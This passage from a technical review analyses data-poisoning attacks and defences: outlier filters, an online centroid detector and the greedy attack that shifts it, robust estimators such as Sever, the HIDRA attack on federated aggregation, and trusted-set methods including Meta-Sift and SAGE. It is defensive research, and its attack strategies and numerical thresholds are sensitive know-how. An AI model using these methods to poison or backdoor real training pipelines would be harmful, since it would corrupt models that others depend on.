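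In the text attacks, the attacker repeated each rounded document two or three times to keep the poison concentrated, because randomised rounding can scatter points too widely in high dimensions. A defender who kept only one copy of each document would cut the poison fraction from 3% to 1.5% or 1%. None of the five filters removed duplicates, so the reported error rates may overstate the damage to a defender who does. The attacker could probably restore much of that damage by varying the copies.

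Deleting near-duplicates would be a stronger response, but it can harm clean data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes attacks on deduplication meant to leak information about the training data. If the defender deletes every copy of a repeated point, the attacker can get a clean example deleted by submitting one mislabelled duplicate. Keeping one copy avoids this, although a rule that ignores labels might keep the mislabelled one. Against approximate deduplication, the attacker adds several points that each resemble the target more than they resemble one another. For instance, if each point has a similarity of 0.9 to the target, any two have a similarity of 0.81 to each other.

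### Why averages respond differently

The sphere and slab are much less sensitive to clusters because they use the average position of each class. At ε = 3%, where poison makes up less than 6% of a class, a distant cluster is still about 94% as far from the estimated centre as from the clean one. To halve that distance, the attacker would need as many poisoned points as clean ones in the class, or about 2,070 on Enron if the classes were equal in size. Six points are enough to reduce the nearest-neighbour score to zero.

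Clustering doesn't help the attacker move the centre either. A class average depends on the sum of the points, so 124 scattered points move it exactly as far as 124 copies at their average position. More distant points move it further, but the sphere limits how distant the poison can be. Koh and colleagues therefore expect the centres to be stable when the poison fraction is small and the clean points in each class lie close together.

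## Bounds that include the attacker's effect on the centre

Koh and colleagues expected the class centres to stay stable at low poison fractions, but they didn't prove a limit on how far an attacker could move them. Other researchers have proved such limits. A 2010 result applies to an ordinary average that the defender keeps updating, and later results apply to estimators designed to resist corrupted data. The later results require an assumption about how widely the clean data spread, but the defender doesn't need to know the true centre.

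### A detector that keeps updating its centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector for attacks on web servers. The detector stores a fixed radius r and a centre c, which is the average of n past requests. It accepts a new request x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r and raises an alarm otherwise. Because normal traffic changes over time, it adds every accepted request to the average. It is in effect a sphere filter with a single class, refitted after every point.

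In this targeted attack, the attacker wants the detector to accept a particular exploit that lies outside the sphere. They know the detector and its current centre, and can send new requests but not change stored ones.

The attacker's best strategy is to place each poisoned request on the boundary of the sphere, on the line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts the request, and the centre and its sphere move a little towards the exploit, so the attacker can place the next request slightly further along the line. Kloft and Laskov call this attack greedy because each step moves the centre as far as possible towards the exploit.

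The speed of the attack depends on which data points the detector discards. The displacement D is the distance that the centre has moved towards the exploit, measured in radii. The last two columns of the table below assume that n is 1,000 and that the attacker sends all the traffic.

| What the detector discards for each new point | Displacement after i poisoned points | Points needed to move 1 radius | Points needed to move 3 radii |
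| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | at most ln(1 + i/n) | at least 1,718 | at least 19,085 |
| A copy of the current average | i/n | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A stored point chosen at random | i/n on average | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |

If the detector keeps every point, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic. If it discards old points, each new point has a weight of 1/n, and the effort grows only in proportion to the distance. Kloft and Laskov reach the same conclusion for a detector that discards its oldest point.

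They also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one. In simulations with 100 stored points, the displacement still grew linearly, even though a poisoned point would tend to replace another poisoned point. With many features, it grew faster than when the detector discarded a copy of the average. On recorded web traffic with 250 stored requests, an attacker with full control had to overwrite at most 35% of them to get any of 20 exploits accepted.

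### An attacker who sends only part of the traffic

The limit becomes much stronger if clean requests keep arriving. Suppose each request comes from the attacker with probability ν. A poisoned request moves the centre forward by r/n. A clean request pulls it back towards its starting point, on average by D times r/n. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives

D = ν / (1 − ν)

After i requests of both kinds, the expected displacement is

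[1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] × ν / (1 − ν)

The bracketed term approaches 1 but never reaches it, so an attacker with 5% of the traffic can't push the expected displacement beyond 0.053 radii, however long the attack continues. Random variation around the expected displacement shrinks as n and i grow.

One of the 20 exploits, which targets the WebDAV feature of a Microsoft web server, lay 0.179 radii outside the sphere. With 1,000 stored requests, an attacker who sent all the traffic would need 179 poisoned requests, or about 196 if the detector kept every request. The exponential growth in effort gives almost no protection against an exploit this close to the boundary. An attacker with 14% of the traffic could expect to move the centre at most 0.163 radii, too little to reach the exploit. With 16% the limit is 0.190 radii, and the formula gives a displacement of 0.179 after about 3,300 requests,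 roughly 530 of them poisoned.

The critical share for this exploit is 15.2%. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, so the bound is tight. The critical shares they calculated for the 20 exploits range from 5.5% to 15.2%. They point out that sending so much traffic to a busy site could be very expensive, but the limit does not protect a site if the attacker can send that much.

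The derivation assumes that the detector accepts every clean request, even after the sphere has moved. In reality, a displaced sphere starts to reject clean requests on its far side, and those requests no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a second version, in which the defender monitors the share of clean requests that the detector rejects. If this false-alarm rate exceeds α, the defender restores a safe state and pauses the updates. The expected displacement is then at most

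(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5%, this limit is 0.058 if α is 0.5% and 0.108 if α is 5%. The second figure is twice the original limit, so the defender has to keep the false-alarm cap well below the attacker's share of the traffic.

Both versions need a clean starting centre, and measuring the false-alarm rate also takes requests that the defender knows to be clean, so part of the protection comes from a trusted set. The analysis also assumes that the average of clean traffic stays the same, which is awkward for a detector that updates because traffic changes. If the clean average drifts towards the exploit, the attacker needs a smaller share than calculated.

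### The same limit for a filter fitted in one pass

The sphere filter of the earlier sections computes its centre once, from the whole pool, but a similar argument applies. Measure positions from the clean centre of one class, and let m be the average position of the poison in that class. With a class poison share of w, the estimated centre lies at wm. If every poisoned point is within r of the estimated centre, then so is their average, which means that (1 − w)‖m‖ ≤ r. The shift of the centre therefore satisfies

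w‖m‖ ≤ r × w / (1 − w)

This is the online limit with w in place of ν. A single cluster of poison on the boundary reaches it, as in the two-dimensional example, where the centre moved 0.6 radii at ε = 30% and could move at most 0.06 radii at ε = 3%. The attacker gains nothing here by spreading the poison out or choosing the order in which it arrives.

The one-pass filter is weaker than the online detector in one respect, because it averages all the points before deleting any, while the online detector never averages a point it has rejected. A single point placed far enough away could therefore move the one-pass filter's centre anywhere before the filter removed it, and the displaced sphere would then delete clean points. The 2017 analysis did not cover this attack because it required all the poison to pass the filter.

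A limit measured in radii can also allow a large shift, because the radius grows with the number of features. In the earlier example with independent features, the radius was about √d, or 28 for 784 features and 299 for 89,527. At ε = 3%, with two equal classes and all the poison in one of them, the limit of 0.06 radii is a distance of 1.7 with 784 features and 18 with 89,527. If the class centres are 6 apart, a shift of 18 makes the slab's direction useless.

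### Why simple robust averages don't solve this

In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019, first published in 2016), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues looked for an estimate of the centre whose error doesn't grow with d. Their adversary inspects the sample and replaces a small share of the points, so it is stronger than the attacker in the poisoning game, who can only add points. The researchers measure corruption as a share of the final sample, as w does within one class.

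If the defender deletes obvious outliers and averages the rest, the error can still be of order w√d, since poison can lie √d from the centre without looking unusual. Several standard substitutes do no better:

- A defender could estimate each coordinate separately, for instance with a median. The attacker can then shift every coordinate by an amount of order w, and d such errors combine to w√d.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the sample. It is quick to compute, but its error can also be of order w√d.
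- The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, avoids the factor of √d, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in d.

### Deleting points that inflate the variance

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoided the factor of √d with a method that runs in polynomial time. It relies on the fact that a small group of points can move the average a long way only if the group lies far out in some direction, which also increases the variance in that direction. The defender can look for this increase without knowing where the centre is or which points are poisoned.

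The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the sample.
2. Find the direction in which the sample has the greatest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data should have, return the average.
4. Otherwise, delete points that lie far out in that direction, and start again.

For one class with a clean variance of 1 in every direction, the variance along the direction of the shift is at least

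(1 − w) + ((1 − w)/w) × shift²

The second term comes from the gap between the clean points and the poison. At ε = 3%, with all the poison in one of two equal classes, (1 − w)/w is about 16.7. The table compares the shifts that a sphere and a variance limit of 2 would allow.

| Features | Largest shift with the sphere | Variance after that shift | Largest shift with a variance limit of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
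| 784 | 1.7 | 48 | 0.25 |
| 89,527 | 18 | about 5,400 | 0.25 |

The values in the last column don't depend on the number of features. They grow roughly in proportion to √w, which is the best possible rate when the defender knows only a limit on the clean data's variance. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and colleagues get an error nearly proportional to w.

The SVD filter of the previous section treats the directions in which the pooled data extend furthest as normal, so a cluster of poisoned points could pass the filter by creating one of those directions. The same clustering makes the poison easier to find with the spectral filter, which looks for poison along the direction of greatest variance.

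The defender no longer needs an oracle for the centre but must still know something about the spread of the clean points. In the simplest version, these points come from a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance matrix. Diakonikolas and colleagues also handle a Gaussian with unknown covariance, using the known relationship between its variance and its higher moments. Real word counts are not Gaussian, and a few common words may vary far more than the rest. A filter designed for equal variance in every direction could delete clean emails for using those words.

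The theory also requires a lot of data. Even without corruption, estimating the centre of a d-dimensional Gaussian to within w takes on the order of d/w² points. For 784 features and a w of 5.7%, that is roughly 240,000 points, while MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training points. With fewer points than the theory requires, clean data can have high variance in some direction by chance.

Even a good estimate of the centre would only bring the sphere and slab filters closer to the oracle filter, which 3% poison already defeated on IMDB.

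### Sever: checking gradients instead of positions

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applies the variance test to the gradients of the training loss, so it doesn't depend on distance from a class centre. A point's gradient is its pull on the model's weights, which for the hinge loss is zero if the margin is above 1. To change the model, poisoned points must have large gradients in a consistent direction, which should increase the variance of the gradients in that direction.

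Sever trains the model on all the data and computes each point's gradient at the trained weights. It subtracts the average gradient, finds the direction in which the remainders vary most, and scores each point by its squared distance along that direction. If the scores are too high overall, Sever draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and deletes the points above it. It repeats these steps on the remaining points until a round deletes none.

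The main theorem requires the gradients of the clean points to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, at every model that the defender might train. Their average must also be close to the gradient of the true loss. If the loss is convex and training finds its minimum, then with a probability of at least 90% the final model's true loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times Rσ√ε, where R is the size of the set of allowed models. (The theorem counts corrupted points as a share of the whole sample, which for small amounts is nearly the same as the poison fraction.)

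This guarantee accounts for the poison's effect on the filter, and none of its terms grows directly with d. But the theorem gives only a rate with an unspecified constant, so unlike the certified upper bound of 2017, it doesn't produce a number such as 0.1 for a particular dataset. A separate theorem for the hinge loss has an error of order ε^(1/4) and needs roughly d/ε points. At ε = 1%, the fourth root is 0.32 before any constants, and d/ε is about 510,000 for Enron, which has 4,137 training emails. Evidence about Sever's performance on spam therefore has to come from experiments.

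### The spam experiment

Diakonikolas and colleagues used the Enron data with an SVM and generated the poison with the algorithm that Koh and colleagues had published in 2018. They tried 96 settings of the attack at poison fractions from 0.5% to 3%. For comparison, they tested six baselines:

- no defence at all
- distance from the class average, as in the sphere filter
- training loss
- the length of a point's gradient
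- the distance of its gradient from the average gradient
- RANSAC, which trains on random subsets of the data and keeps the best model

The experiments used a simpler version of Sever than the theorem covers. It deleted a fixed share of the highest-scoring points in each class, in two rounds, instead of using a random threshold. The defender set this share high enough to remove all the poison even if the attacker had put it in the smaller class, which requires knowing ε. The researchers also used clean data to choose the regularisation strength.

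At ε = 1%, the most damaging attack on Sever gave a test error of 7.34%, compared with about 3% without poison. The most damaging attacks on the baselines gave errors of 13.43% to 20.48%.

At ε = 3%, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error was at most 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks, but the other six did much more damage. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisoned points correctly, with zero gradient, so Sever could not detect them. After the filter removed other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified the undetected ones and their scores rose. With a third round of filtering, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

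The third round worked, but the researchers added it after seeing which attacks had succeeded, whereas a defender would have to choose the number of rounds in advance. The attacks also came from an algorithm designed to attack other filters, and the researchers then selected the settings that hurt Sever most. An attacker who planned around Sever's scores from the start might do better, for instance by adding more poison that stays hidden through the early rounds.

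Diakonikolas and colleagues name the variance assumption as the main weakness of the method. Real datasets, even clean ones, often have a few directions with large variance, and the method could miss poison placed along them. They also note that the method works best when the features have small covariance and predict the label well, and they suggest learning such features from data. They report that the datasets they tested appeared to satisfy the variance assumption.

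### Attacks planned against these estimators

Later researchers designed attacks specifically against robust mean estimators, mostly in federated learning, where many clients compute updates to a shared model on their own data and a server averages the updates. A malicious client can send any vector, which gives the attacker more control than adding emails to a training set.

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents an attack called HIDRA. It puts all the corrupted vectors at one location, just close enough to the average to keep the variance below the filter's threshold. This resembles the boundary attack on the online detector, with a limit on variance instead of distance. The filter deletes none of the corrupted vectors, and the average shifts by order √ε, where ε here is the share of malicious clients. The theoretical limit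 has the same order, so HIDRA is consistent with the theorem and shows that an attacker can reach the limit.

The serious damage comes from a shortcut in practical implementations. Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes time proportional to d³, which Choudhary and colleagues estimate at about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 dimensions. Existing implementations therefore split each vector into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each block separately. HIDRA shifts every block by the permitted amount, and these shifts combine into a total that again grows in proportion to √d. A model with 1.7 million parameters has about 1,700 blocks, so the total shift is about √1,700, or 41, times as large as the shift in one block.

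With 20 of 100 clients malicious, HIDRA cut an image classifier's accuracy on the MNIST digits from 94% to 7%. It also cut accuracy by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and by 62 points on CIFAR10 (colour photographs). Earlier attacks had little effect under the same conditions. An attacker who could see only the malicious clients' data still did severe damage on the first two datasets, but reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 by 26 points instead of 62.

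These experiments don't directly test Sever on spam. Diakonikolas and colleagues computed the direction of greatest variance from the full gradients, with all 5,116 features together, so an attacker had no separate blocks to exploit. More generally, a guarantee proved for the full calculation doesn't cover an approximation of it. HIDRA's targets also need a variance threshold, and Choudhary and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small set of clean samples, which again makes the defender rely on trusted data.

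In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) address both weaknesses with a filter called RandEigen. It uses a fast randomised method to approximate the direction of greatest variance, so it can process the whole vector at once. Instead of using a fixed threshold, it stops filtering when the variance changes little between rounds. They report that RandEigen mitigated all ten attacks they tried, including HIDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when there was no attack. Since HIDRA targets deterministic filters with known thresholds, this result doesn't show how well RandEigen would resist an attack planned around its own stopping rule.

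RandEigen's guarantee still requires the corrupted share to be below 1/12, or about 8%, although the filter also worked in experiments at 20%. It also requires the clean vectors to be stable, meaning roughly that deleting any small group of them, up to five times the corrupted share, barely changes their average. Rare but legitimate examples with unusual gradients could violate this condition, and the filter might then delete them as poison. Lee and colleagues also caution that their guarantee limits only the shift in the average at each training step. An attack that stays within that limit at every step could still achieve its goal over the whole training run.

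## Fitting the filter on a trusted clean sample

Robust estimators limit how far poison can move a centre, but the defender still computes that centre from poisoned data. Fitting the filter on a trusted set avoids this. How close the result comes to the oracle filter depends on the trusted set's size and whether it is really clean.

### Targets that no online attacker can reach

Wang and colleagues analysed this kind of filter for a learner that updates its weights after every example. The learner uses logistic regression, and an accepted example (x, y) changes the weights as follows:

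new θ = θ + η × p × yx

Here η is the learning rate, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model fits the example badly. The attacker knows the filter and all the clean data, can insert poison anywhere in the stream, and wants the final weights to match those of a chosen target model.

Since η and p are positive, every example pushes the weights in the direction yx, and the filter determines which directions are available. For the slab, the important condition is

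s₊ ≤ ⟨μ₊, μ₊ − μ₋⟩ and s₋ ≤ −⟨μ₋, μ₊ − μ₋⟩

When both inequalities hold, no accepted example can reduce ⟨θ, μ₊ − μ₋⟩, the difference between the model's scores for the two centres. An attacker therefore can't reach a target model for which this difference is lower than for the starting model, however many points they add.

In the example with centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the right-hand sides are both 18, so a threshold of 6 easily satisfies the condition. Every accepted positive point lies between 2 and 4 on the horizontal axis and raises the horizontal weight. Accepted negative points also raise it, because their labels reverse the direction of the update. If the weight starts at zero, no attack can make it negative.

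The sphere also blocks a target if, for both classes, every accepted point pushes the weights away from it. But if either sphere contains the origin, it admits short points in every direction, so the attacker can push the weights anywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that a simple attack then works, in which each poisoned point is placed along the line from the current weights to the target and shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor.

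This difference favours the slab in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 784 features, each sphere has a radius of about 28, so it contains the origin if its centre is only 3 away. With the same centres, the slab could extend up to 3 on either side of each centre and still meet its condition. If the features were normally distributed, a slab that wide would keep more than 99% of the clean points.

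The guarantee is narrower than the 2017 certified upper bound, because it rules out particular target models but doesn't limit the error rate. A model with weights (0.5, 5) scores the two centres in the right order but misclassifies a positive point at (3, −1). The slab doesn't rule out such a model, because it doesn't constrain the vertical direction.

### Experiments with a clean initial sample

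Wang and colleagues tested the sphere, the slab and a third filter that limits only the length of x. The attacker's target was the exact reverse of the model that the clean stream produces.

| Dataset | Features | Trusted set | Clean stream | Poisoned points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bags against sandals | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
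| IMDB | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

The slab blocked the attacks over the widest range of thresholds, including some that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The length limit never ruled out the target, though a tight limit slowed the attack. The measured boundaries didn't always match the predicted ones. With a tight threshold, the attacker sometimes ran out of poisoned points before reaching a target that is reachable in theory, but a higher learning rate let the attacker reach it.

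In a second set of experiments, the attacker controlled a random 10% of the positions in the stream and couldn't see future examples. It tried to cause errors on clean examples throughout the stream. The slab again did best on all four datasets, and the sphere did better than the length limit on all of them except IMDB. The error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because a stricter filter also slowed learning.

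Two constructed cases help explain why IMDB was the hardest dataset to defend. In both, the defender uses only the length limit and the attacker adds 10% poison. In the first case, a single feature determines the label, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example has only one of them, but a poisoned example can change 1,000 weights at once. Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

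These results support the slab, but the IMDB test was much easier than the one in the 2017 and 2018 papers. It used 100 features from a text model instead of 89,527 word counts.

### Sampling error and contamination

A centre computed from a trusted set can be wrong because the sample is small or because some of it is poisoned. Suppose each class has 784 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the true centres are 6 apart, and the defender averages m trusted points per class. Each estimated centre will be about √(784/m) from the true one. If a share c of one class's trusted points is poison, displaced by a distance D, the poison shifts that class's estimated centre by c × D. The table uses c = 2% and D = 28, the typical distance of a clean point from its centre.

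| Trusted points per class (m) | Sampling error of each centre | Slab tilt from sampling error | Shift from 2% poison | Slab tilt from poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4.0 | 43° | 0.56 | 5° |
| 500 | 1.25 | 16° | 0.56 | 5° |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 5° | 0.56 | 5° |

The tilt from sampling combines the errors in both centres, and the tilt from poison is calculated for a shift at right angles to the line between them. Collecting more data reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the shift from poison if the poisoned share of the data stays the same.

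For a small trusted set, sampling error is the larger problem, at least for the slab. With 50 points per class, the slab would point 43 degrees away from the right direction even without any attack on the trusted set. An attacker who knows the filter can exploit that error but can't choose its direction. Sampling error barely affects the sphere, since a typical clean point would be 28.3 from the estimated centre instead of 28. Pixels in real images are correlated, which probably makes the sampling error smaller than in the table.

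Contamination of the trusted set is more dangerous when the poison can lie further from the centre. Nothing filters this set, so one poisoned point among 500 at a distance of 280 would move the centre as far as ten at a distance of 28. Wang and colleagues describe in an appendix how an attacker could divide poison between the classes of the slab's initial sample, but they report no results for such an attack.

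Removing both errors would only reproduce the oracle filter, including its weakness on IMDB.

### Five defences with poison in the trusted set

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured what contamination does to five defences that rely on a trusted set. All five work with neural networks for images, and four of them deal with backdoors:

- The frequency detector looks for poisoned images.
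- MNTD judges whether a model contains a backdoor.
- Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors from trained models.
- MW-Net reduces the influence of wrongly labelled examples during training.

| Defence | Measure | With a clean trusted set | Poison added to the trusted set | With the contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency detector | Poison found (higher is better) | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
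| MNTD | Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 99.92% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Test accuracy (higher is better) | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The abstract reports that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% poison in the trusted set, and Han and colleagues repeat this claim for all five defences. Only I-BAU strictly fits it, at 0.8% poison. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy at 20% contamination but was still about twelve points better than no defence. Since the comparison includes only one contaminated set per defence, it doesn't show the contamination level at which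 each one starts to fail.

These failures don't carry over directly to the sphere and slab. A class average changes in proportion to the share of poison, whereas one bad image out of 100 was enough to ruin the frequency detector. Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's sensitivity to how it retrains the model. I-BAU adds a trigger to some trusted images but keeps their correct labels, which trains the model to ignore the trigger. Because it does this with fewer images than Neural Cleanse, a few poisoned ones can undo this training.

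### Finding clean examples in a poisoned pool

A defender without a separate trusted source has to take the trusted set from the pool. A random sample is unlikely to be clean unless it is small. At a poison fraction of 3%, a sample of 20 points has about a 55% chance of containing no poison, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance, and a sample of 1,000 has almost no chance.

Zeng and colleagues tested five existing outlier scores by using each to pick the 100 most normal-looking images from each CIFAR-10 class under four attacks. One method picked the images closest to their class average, using the same distance that the sphere filter uses to remove outliers. Under a label-flipping attack, 92% of the images it picked from the attacked class were clean, compared with 83.3% for random selection. It matched random selection under two other attacks and did worse under the fourth.

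None of the five methods selected a set that was more than 94% clean in the attacked class under any of the four attacks. One method, which measured distance from a class image reconstructed from a trained model, selected only poisoned examples under the Narcissus attack. This fits the earlier results for clustered poison.

Human inspection also missed most of one type of poison. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional data labellers and gave each one 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labellers missed about 8% of the poison when the attacker had changed only labels, about 11% when the attacker had changed both images and labels, and more than 86%, which is close to guessing, when the attacker had changed only images. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images as poisoned. The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and inspectors might do better with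 larger ones.

### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, is based on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should predict poisoned examples badly. It therefore searches for a split of the pool where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If most of the pool is clean, the larger part should be clean too.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, which a small neural network computes from the example's loss. Training alternates between updating the classifier on the weighted data and updating the weights so that low-weight examples have a high loss. Meta-Sift repeats this with several classifiers and randomly altered copies of the images, averages the weights, and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class.

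On CIFAR-10, all 1,000 selected images were clean under each of twelve attacks. The same was true in every setting tested on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Selection on CIFAR-10 took about 500 seconds, while three of the older methods needed 5,411 seconds just to train their model. When I-BAU used the selected images, a standard backdoor attack on traffic signs succeeded 10.65% of the time, compared with 12.58% for a clean trusted set and 96.55% for a random sample of the pool.

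Meta-Sift's selections became less pure when it had to select more images. On the traffic-sign data, it could pick about 4,000 clean images, a tenth of the total, under targeted label flipping. Under the Narcissus attack, which changes only the images, precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 selected images.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked Meta-Sift. In one test they altered the poisoned images to have a low loss under a clean model, and in another to get high weights from previously trained copies of Meta-Sift. The poison received higher weights in the first test, but the top 1,000 images were still clean in both. The researchers leave open whether an attacker who optimised against the full procedure might do better. The method also assumes that poison is a minority of each class.

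The examples Meta-Sift selects might suit a sphere or slab less well than they suit the defences tested. Meta-Sift tends to select examples with a low loss, so it may leave out unusual clean ones. A defender who set the sphere's radius from such a sample would probably make it too small and delete clean data.

### Using verified poison as well

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, needs only 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned. That is far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares each remaining image with the verified ones. It first converts all the images into lists of 256 features, using a neural network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. It then estimates the probability that an image is poisoned:

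estimate = (total weight of the verified poison) / (total weight of all verified images)

The weight of a verified image is exp(τ × similarity), where τ is a learned scale and similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two images' feature lists. SAGE deletes an image if the estimate is at least 0.5. With a τ of 13, one of the values in the paper, an image has to be about 0.18 more similar to the two poisoned examples than to the twenty clean ones for SAGE to delete it.

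Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that aim to get one chosen image misclassified. Each attack slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images and left the labels correct. Averaged over 20 trials, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 in every setting and deleted 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean. The attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence.

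Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop, with success rates falling from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poison, but the success rate of the one attack tested there fell from 30% to 10%.

For comparison, Han and colleagues also ran Meta-Sift and deleted the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, which removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. But Zeng and colleagues intended Meta-Sift to find a small clean set at the top of the ranking, which this comparison doesn't test.

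The two verified poisons are hard to obtain. When 1% of the images are poisoned, a defender who checks images at random must examine about 200 to find two, even if they recognise every poisoned image they see. Ordinary visual inspection misses most poison of this kind, so Han and colleagues assume a forensic investigation.

SAGE also requires the images verified as clean to be clean, and the experiments don't test what happens when some aren't. Judging by the formula, SAGE seems to tolerate few mistakes. Suppose two of the twenty "clean" images are poisoned, and a poisoned candidate is equally similar to those two and the two correctly labelled as poisoned. The estimate can't reach 0.5, because half of the poison's weight counts as clean and the other eighteen images lower the estimate further. With only one mistake, the estimate could still reach two thirds.

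An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that two examples no longer represent the rest. Han and colleagues call this the more fundamental threat and leave it for future work.

### Groups that a small sample misses

A trusted set can be free of poison and still fail to represent all of the clean data. In experiments where the verified clean images were chosen at random, without balancing the classes, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. With balanced classes, it deleted 180 to 220, although the paper's main results imply 350 to 510 for the same attacks, which is still far fewer than with random selection.

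A trusted sample with balanced classes can still miss smaller groups within those classes. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that trusted sets of 10 to 1,000 examples will usually contain too few members of minority groups, so defences may delete clean minority examples as poison. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no members of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

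The researchers tested EPIc, a defence that uses no trusted set and deletes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% when they stopped it from deleting examples from underrepresented groups. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so a defender who checked only that figure would have missed the harm.

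Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest using a trusted set with balanced groups, but note that it may be hard to keep one free of poison and to collect enough labelled minority examples.

### Why not train on the trusted data alone?

A defender with enough trusted data could train on it and ignore everything else. Fitting a filter on trusted data is therefore useful only if it takes less clean data than training the model would.

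The image experiments give this some support. Zeng and colleagues say that Meta-Sift can reliably select roughly 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model but enough for most existing defences. SAGE's twenty clean images would be even less useful for training.

The evidence for the sphere and slab is weaker. In the second set of experiments by Wang and colleagues, the MNIST-1-7 stream had 1,000 examples, as many as the trusted set. For IMDB, the trusted set was five times as large as the stream. The paper doesn't compare the filtered models with models trained on the trusted sets alone, so we can't tell whether the untrusted data helped.

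The trusted sample needs to be much larger when there are more features. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, limiting the slab's tilt due to sampling error to 5 degrees with 89,527 features would take about 571,000 trusted points per class, but IMDB has only 25,000 training reviews in total. With the 100 features that Wang and colleagues used, 2,500 points per class would keep the tilt below 3 degrees.

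Reducing the number of features makes a small trusted set more practical, but the defender also has to trust whatever produces those features. Wang and colleagues trained their text model on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and Han and colleagues trained their image network on CIFAR-100. Both defences depend on that data being free of poison.

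## How the assumption was stated, and how later papers described the filters

Most defenders have neither the true class centres nor a trusted set, so the 7% and 10% limits that the 2017 paper certified for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish don't apply to their filters. Readers could miss this, depending on how much of the paper they read and which later paper led them to it.

### Abstract, introduction and body

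In their abstract, Steinhardt and colleagues said they assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be close, and that outliers among the clean points have little effect on the model. They didn't mention the oracle. They wrote that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish are resilient "even under a simple defense", but gave no poison fraction. Someone who read only the abstract would probably think any defender could run the filter.

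The list of assumptions is correct, since the calculation needs those two for either kind of filter. But the claim of resilience depends on where the centres come from. With estimated centres, the same paper supports the claim up to 5% poison and contradicts it at 30%. The abstract also omits that the filter that failed on IMDB was the oracle, which makes that result worse for defenders than the abstract suggests.

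The introduction is much clearer, because Steinhardt and colleagues explained that the "oracle" knows the true class centres and contrasted it with "a more realistic defender" who uses poisoned ones. They gave the 5% result and the 40% error at 30% poison, and called the latter "much higher than the upper bound of 7% for the oracle defense". Later they said that oracle defenders "are not implementable in practice", and named their two experimental sections after the two kinds of filter.

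The paper disclosed the assumption, although its closing discussion also leaves out the oracle and the weaker filter. That discussion warns against treating the bounds as guarantees for a deployed system, but for the separate reason that the calculation needs clean data.

Steinhardt and colleagues overstated one result in their introduction. They wrote that they could "still certify" both image datasets at up to 5% poison with estimated centres, but in the body they gave a figure, 0.12, only for MNIST-1-7 and described the Dogfish results as "qualitatively similar". Their method for estimated centres also samples the attack weights at random, so "certify" is too strong for either dataset.

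### What the referees asked

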